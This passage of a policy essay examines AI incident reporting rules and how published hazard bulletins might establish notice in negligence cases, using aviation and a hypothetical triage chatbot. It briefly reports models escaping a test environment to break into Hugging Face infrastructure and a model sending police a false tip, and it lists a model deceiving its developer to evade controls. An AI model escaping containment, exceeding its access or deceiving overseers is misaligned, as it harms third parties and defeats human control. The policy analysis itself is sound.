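Even then, the guidance would not help the clinic, because a triage chatbot telling a breathless patient to wait is not a loss of control. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin about a May meeting of more than 400 people, lists information sharing and the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work.

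H.R. 9333, the federal bill from June 2026, might eventually apply to failures like the clinic's. McGregor describes it as covering the full range of incident terms, from vulnerabilities to adverse events, and starting with voluntary reporting.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when the models escaped the test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. It was the most prominent AI safety incident of the year. California officials said it fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting under the state's law, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the research organisation GovAI.

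The amending bill for New York's law shows how high such a threshold is. It recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes true, meaning that one incident kills or seriously injures more than fifty people or does more than $1 billion of damage.
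- A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

California's definition is nearly the same. A model can break into another company's computers without hurting anyone or causing close to $1 billion in damage, so the breach would probably not have been reportable in New York either, in which case the 72-hour deadline would not have applied.

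In Europe, by contrast, OpenAI did notify the authorities. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that the breach was reportable under the AI Act, but they warn that future incidents may not be. The code of practice sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, whether or not they injure anyone. GovAI adds that the European rules require neither an independent investigation nor routine sharing of lessons with other developers.

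Other companies had notice because OpenAI told the public about the escape. Anyone running similar tests could read about it that summer and check their own test environments. GovAI observes that the public has learned of the recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, their victims and government evaluators. If OpenAI had told only the European authorities, another developer with the same weakness could fairly have said that it had no way of knowing.

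A reporting deadline is also less useful when the developer detects the incident late. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. New York's 72-hour deadline starts when the developer learns of an incident or has good reason to believe one has occurred, so a company could meet the deadline and still leave the people affected uninformed for two months.

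### Confidential reports in aviation

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by setting up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew report their own mistakes and the hazards they notice. NASA's analysts read the reports and may call the reporter with questions. They then remove names and other identifying details, put reports in a public database, and send alerts to whoever can fix the problem. The system makes hazards public while keeping people's identities confidential, a separation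 the AI laws lack.

Reporters also get limited immunity. The FAA can still record that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident, the pilot reported it within ten days, and the FAA has found no other violation in the past five years. NASA has no power to punish anyone, and the FAA may not use the reports for enforcement unless they concern a crime or an accident.

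McGregor credits aviation's blameless culture for the willingness to report, without giving figures. People file tens of thousands of reports every year, but that total doesn't show how much of the reporting is due to the immunity rather than to confidentiality or professional habit.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that the FAA's systems captured 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. In the median study of drug reactions, only 6% reached the authorities. Because striking wildlife is not an offence, the FAA figure can't be used to judge whether immunity increases reporting. It does suggest that reporting can be nearly complete when the event is obvious and the reporter has little to fear.

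Most wildlife reports reached the FAA through one central system, but at least ten others also contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7% that had also come from elsewhere. Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary FAA programmes for different groups of workers, and suggest that AI may need similar variety because developers, vendors and users each see part of an incident. In the clinic's case, the vendor has the logs and the nurse knows what happened to the patient.

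Aviation's immunity would not suit AI as well, because it protects pilots from their regulator, and AI companies worry at least as much about lawsuits from injured people. Removing names would also protect a frontier developer less than it protects a pilot. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers, so a detailed account of what a model did may reveal who made it.

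### What a useful warning would contain

Wei and Heim studied reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, rail and medicine, and found that a reporting system requires choices along seven dimensions. They do not recommend a single design for AI. The last column of the table is an inference about which choices would best give deployers notice.

| Dimension | Options that Wei and Heim list | Choice that would help deployers |
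|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | Learning, with penalties left to a separate system |
| Who submits and receives reports | Users, victims, outsiders, companies, employees, governments | Anyone may submit; an agency that cannot punish them receives |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety, including dangerous advice |
| How far the risk went | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Near misses and harm |
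| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory for serious harm, voluntary for near misses |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential, so the agency can ask questions |
| What follows a report | Sharing, disclosure, audit or regulatory action | A public bulletin, sent to affected deployers |

The goal of a reporting system affects most of the other design choices. Wei and Heim found that few systems pursue both learning and accountability, because people who fear a fine will not volunteer their mistakes. They suggest that a government wanting both may need separate systems. New York links the two, since the office that receives incident reports must consider passing them to the attorney general, who can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation of the RAISE Act.

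Raw reports make poor warnings even when they are public, as the MAUDE entries with no identified problem showed. It would be better for an agency to read them and publish a short bulletin once it understood the hazard. Suppose the clinic's vendor releases version 4.2 of its chatbot on 3 March 2027, and the new version treats breathlessness as mild if the patient mentions having an inhaler. Six weeks later an agency publishes this:

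- Product: the vendor's triage chatbot, version 4.2 only.
- Hazard: it may tell breathless patients who mention an inhaler to wait.
- Cases: 12 confirmed in about 30,000 conversations of this kind. Three patients suffered serious harm, and staff caught the other nine errors in time.
- Precaution: switch on the setting that sends these patients to a nurse.
- Status: open since 15 April 2027.

No current American AI law would produce such a bulletin. New York's reporting form must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. It need not cover which version failed, what triggered the failure or how to prevent another.

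A vendor can easily supply the number of conversations because its computers can log every one, whereas the number of times hospitals use a device is harder to supply. If the vendor regards its sales as a trade secret, the agency could publish a range. A range from 10,000 to 100,000 would be much better than nothing, though the highest possible rate would be ten times the lowest.

Because injuries are rare, including near misses helps the agency see a pattern sooner. In this example, they raise the number of cases from three to twelve. GovAI recommends requiring frontier developers to report near misses. Deployers may be more willing to report near misses voluntarily than injuries, because a near miss gives nobody a legal claim. However, a near miss can still be evidence of notice if a later patient is harmed.

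GovAI's other recommendations mostly aim to get better facts from developers. Reporting rules would cover training, testing and internal use. GovAI also recommends more reliable ways to tell whose agent did something and independent investigations of serious incidents. Developers would have to preserve specified data, plan how to fix failures and share the lessons across the industry. These measures would have suited the Hugging Face breach, but sharing lessons among developers would not warn the clinic. The brief's recommendations do not spell out the further step of extending the measures to deployers.

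A small clinic may not see a published bulletin, so someone should also deliver it. All fifty states already require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information. CISA's *Cybersecurity Performance Goals (CPGs)* recommend that contracts require vendors to tell customers about security incidents within a set time. This idea could be extended beyond security. A clinic could ask for the same clause to cover dangerous advice, and the law could require the vendor to forward every bulletin about its product.

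When version 4.3 fixes the fault, the agency should mark the bulletin as closed and give the date. Otherwise clinics will keep paying for a precaution they no longer need, and current hazards will be harder to find among the resolved ones. But the agency should not delete the bulletin, because a court may need to know what was public on the day a patient was harmed. It also shouldn't rely on the vendor's claim that the fault is fixed. Somebody should test the new version on the cases the old one got wrong, and the agency should reopen the bulletin if the new version fails.

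### Four legal effects

Lawmakers and courts would still have to decide what effect a well-designed incident record should have in a negligence case. The law could treat the record as automatic notice to everyone, as it treats a recorded mortgage. It could presume notice after an official bulletin names a hazard and a precaution, but let the deployer prove otherwise. Courts could weigh the record along with the other evidence, as they mostly do now. Or the law could exclude it from evidence. Wei and Heim's framework and GovAI's recommendations don't specify which effect a record should have, so the comparison that follows is an inference from the rulings and audits.

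Suppose the clinic never reads the inhaler bulletin. On 1 July 2027 its chatbot tells a breathless patient with an inhaler to wait, and the patient goes into respiratory failure. About 500 of the clinic's 20,000 conversations a year involve breathless patients with inhalers. At the bulletin's rate of one serious injury per 10,000 such conversations, the clinic should expect 0.05 injuries a year. If each injury costs $1 million, the expected loss is $50,000 a year. Sending all 500 patients to a nurse at $10 a call would cost $5,000. This precaution costs far less than the expected loss and would have sent this patient to a nurse, so the case depends on whether the clinic had notice of the risk.

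Under **automatic notice**, the patient wins easily. A patient injured in March, the day after another clinic filed the first report, would also win easily, even though nobody had checked whether the report was true. To protect itself, the clinic would have to read every report. If the system took in 50,000 reports a year and each cost $10 to read, the clinic would spend $500,000 a year, ten times the harm from this fault. A hospital chain could spread that cost over many sites, but a practice with two doctors could not. Vendors would also have a strong reason to discourage customers from reporting, since each report would expose every other customer to liability.

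Suppose the law gives deployers 30 days to act on a bulletin. From 15 May, a court would presume that the clinic knew of the hazard. The patient was injured in July, so the clinic would have to rebut the presumption. It might show that the vendor had assured it in writing that the chatbot still used version 4.1. The vendor would then be the more natural defendant. Being too busy to open the message would not be enough. If the agency issued 40 bulletins a year about health chatbots, reading them all would cost the clinic $400.

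The presumption would cover only notice, so the patient would still have to prove breach and causation. A clinic could argue that it took a different precaution that worked as well as the one in the bulletin. The presumption would not help a patient injured in April, but that patient could still offer the earlier reports as evidence.

If the court treats the bulletin as evidence to weigh, the patient would probably win here too, because the bulletin describes the same version, the same fault and a cheap precaution. But the lawyers would first have to argue whether a clinic of this size should have been looking for such bulletins, and each side might hire an expert. A patient with a smaller loss might not find a lawyer willing to take the case. This approach can be fair to small deployers because a court can expect less of them, but nobody can tell them in advance what they need to read.

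**Exclusion.** If the law kept the bulletin and the reports out of evidence, the patient would have to prove notice some other way, perhaps with a news story or an email from the vendor. Even a clinic that had read the bulletin and ignored it might escape liability. Congress already bars the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in civil suits for damages, although anyone can read them. Injured passengers can still show the jury the investigators' factual findings, so they lose less than this patient would.

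| Legal effect | Fairness to small deployers | Compensation | Willingness to report | Burden of search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic notice | Poor, because everyone has the same duty | Easiest to obtain | Probably lowest | Every report |
| Presumption after a bulletin | Good, if bulletins reach them and leave time to act | Easier once the period for acting has passed | Depends on how the law treats the underlying reports | A few relevant bulletins |
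| Evidence to weigh | Flexible but unpredictable | Depends on the court and the money for experts | Some deterrence, of unknown size | Unclear |
| Exclusion | Protects careful and careless deployers alike | Hardest to obtain | Probably highest | No legal reason to search |

The presumption is the best option overall, but only for bulletins. Unverified reports are too numerous and uneven to support a presumption, so courts should keep weighing them as evidence. Some protection for reporters would also make sense, and GovAI recommends trying safe harbours to encourage candid, early reports. One version would shield inadvertent near misses from regulatory penalties, as in aviation. Another would keep a clinic's voluntary report of a near miss out of a lawsuit against that clinic, as the device law does for hospitals.

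A legal presumption might make bulletins harder to publish. A vendor has much more reason to fight a bulletin that will count against its customers in court, and an agency that expects a fight may wait for more proof than it needs. The agency would also need more staff to read reports than the car regulator had when it missed the defect in General Motors' ignition switch.

For these reasons, the presumption should work in only one direction. A deployer should not be able to cite the lack of a bulletin as proof that nobody could have known of a hazard. For example, a hospital study described the cancer risk from morcellators before the FDA had received any reports of it.
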